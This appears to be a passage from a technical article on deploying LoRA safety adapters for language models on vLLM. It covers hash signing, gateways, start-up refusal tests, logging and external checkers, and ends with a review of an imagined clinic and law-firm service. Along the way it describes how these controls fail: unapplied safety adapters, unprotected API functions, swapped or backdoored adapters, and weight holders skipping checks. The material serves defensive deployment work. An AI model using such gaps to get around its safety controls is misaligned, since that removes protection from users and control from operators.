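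A digital signature on the list of hashes prevents an intruder without the signing key from replacing both a file and its recorded hash. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026), an article from a server software vendor, recommends identifying adapters by hash instead of by a label such as "latest", storing them privately, and signing a record of who trained each one on what data. These measures don't make an adapter safe, because a signature on a harmful adapter only shows that somebody approved it. Hash checks at loading also miss later changes to the weights in memory, and vLLM loads files from its own cache without checking their integrity.

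The server should refuse to answer if the safety adapter is missing or doesn't match. Customers shouldn't be able to name adapters themselves. They can choose a product, such as "medical assistant", and a gateway (a program between customers and the server) can translate that into an approved combination. An unknown name should produce an error, never an answer from the base model. With this safeguard, a damaged file can take the whole service offline. The safeguard can't detect an adapter that has loaded correctly but has no effect, as when the server's settings exclude the matrices it changes.

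Operators should load approved adapters when the server starts and keep run-time loading off. Red Hat suggests automatic rules that block any server configuration with run-time loading enabled, and network rules that let only the gateway contact the model server. vLLM recommends a gateway that forwards requests only for permitted functions, because its API key leaves some functions unprotected. These restrictions don't stop an authorised administrator from making a mistake or approving a harmful file.

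A refusal test at start-up, repeated after every change, can catch an adapter that is present but not working. It needs far fewer prompts than the acceptance test because it only has to show whether the adapter is active. Mou and colleagues' adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reduced the jailbreak success rate from about 40% to 8%, so 100 similar prompts would produce about 8 harmful answers with the adapter and 40 without it. If the server is set not to start when more than 20 answers are harmful, the chance of a wrong decision is below one in 10,000 whether or not the adapter is working, provided the prompts are independent and similar to those in the original test.

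An adapter running at reduced strength might still pass the first check. To catch this, the operator can compare the model's next-word probabilities on a few stored prompts with values recorded during the acceptance test, allowing for small rounding differences. Neither check will reveal a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the prompts.

The log should record the hash and strength of every adapter applied to each request. Names aren't enough, because vLLM can replace an adapter without changing its name. If the safety adapter was missing for four hours, the operator can use the log to find the answers that need review. An intruder who controls the server could falsify the log, so the operator should store a copy elsewhere.

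The last safeguard is a separate checker that runs outside the model and reads requests or answers, so the service has some protection even if the safety adapter is missing. The checker will miss some harmful answers and block some harmless ones. It also gives no protection against users who can contact the model server directly.

These measures work only while the operator controls the computer. Someone who holds the weights can skip the hash check, the start-up test and the checker, and keep only the adapters they want.

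### Why keep safety separate at all

A separate file makes problems quick to fix. If users discover a new jailbreak, the developer can train a new version of the adapter and send servers an 84-megabyte file instead of a 16-gigabyte model. If the new version refuses too many harmless requests, the operator can go back to the old one just as quickly. Each version still needs an acceptance test, which will probably take longer than the training.

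Keeping safety training in a separate adapter makes it easier to audit. An auditor can run the same prompts with and without the adapter and see what it changes. If safety training was mixed in with the rest of a model's training, there may be no version of the model without it to compare against.

Safety rules can differ by setting. A service for hospital pharmacists should answer questions about lethal doses that a homework helper for children should refuse. For five sets of rules, one 8-billion-parameter model with five rank-16 adapters takes about 16.4 gigabytes, compared with 80 for five merged models. But vLLM applies only one adapter per request, so a safety adapter would leave no room for a task adapter unless the developer combines the two in advance.

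Apple needed new adapters for every new base model, which suggests that the upkeep can be considerable. Developers can get most of the benefits of a separate adapter without serving it separately in production. They can keep the adapter file in their own records, merge it into the base model for each release, and return to an earlier merged model if something goes wrong. Serving the adapter separately makes most sense when the rules differ between customers, or when fixes must go out faster than the company can distribute a whole model.

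### Reviewing an imagined service

Suppose a company runs an 8-billion-parameter chat model on vLLM for clinics and law firms. It has a rank-8 safety adapter, medical and legal adapters it trained itself, and a customer-service adapter downloaded from a public site. Customers name the adapter they want in each request. The company has tested the safety adapter thoroughly, and the server requires an API key.

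A reviewer starts by sending the same harmful requests under every available model name. The model refuses them under the safety adapter's name but answers many under the other four, including the base model's. The safety adapter works as intended, but no clinic or law firm is using it, because vLLM applies only one adapter to each request.

The reviewer then checks the configuration and finds that someone switched on run-time loading during development and never switched it off. Every computer on the office network can reach the server's functions, including those that don't check the key. The server also downloads the latest version of the customer-service adapter each time it restarts, so the adapter's publisher could change the service's behaviour without the company's approval.

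The company merges the safety adapter into the base model and removes the original from the server. It switches off run-time loading, puts a gateway in front, and records the hashes of the merged model and the three task adapters. Customers can now reach the merged model alone or with any one of the task adapters, for a total of four combinations.

All four combinations need testing. The company wants fewer than 1% of plain harmful requests to get a harmful answer. A single combination would have to give no harmful answers to 299 prompts. With four, the company uses 437 prompts for each, which keeps the chance of wrongly passing any of them below 5%. It also tests jailbreak resistance, over-refusal and accuracy, since the task adapters were trained on the unmerged model and may work less well on the merged one.

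Suppose the merged model and the medical and legal combinations pass, but the customer-service combination gives nine harmful answers. The company can't retrain that adapter with safety examples mixed into the original data, because the publisher hasn't released the data. A repair tool might reduce the failures, but it wouldn't rule out a backdoor. The company has thousands of its own customer-service conversations, so it removes the downloaded adapter and trains a replacement on those, plus examples of refusals. Until the replacement passes the same tests, customer-service requests go to the merged model alone.
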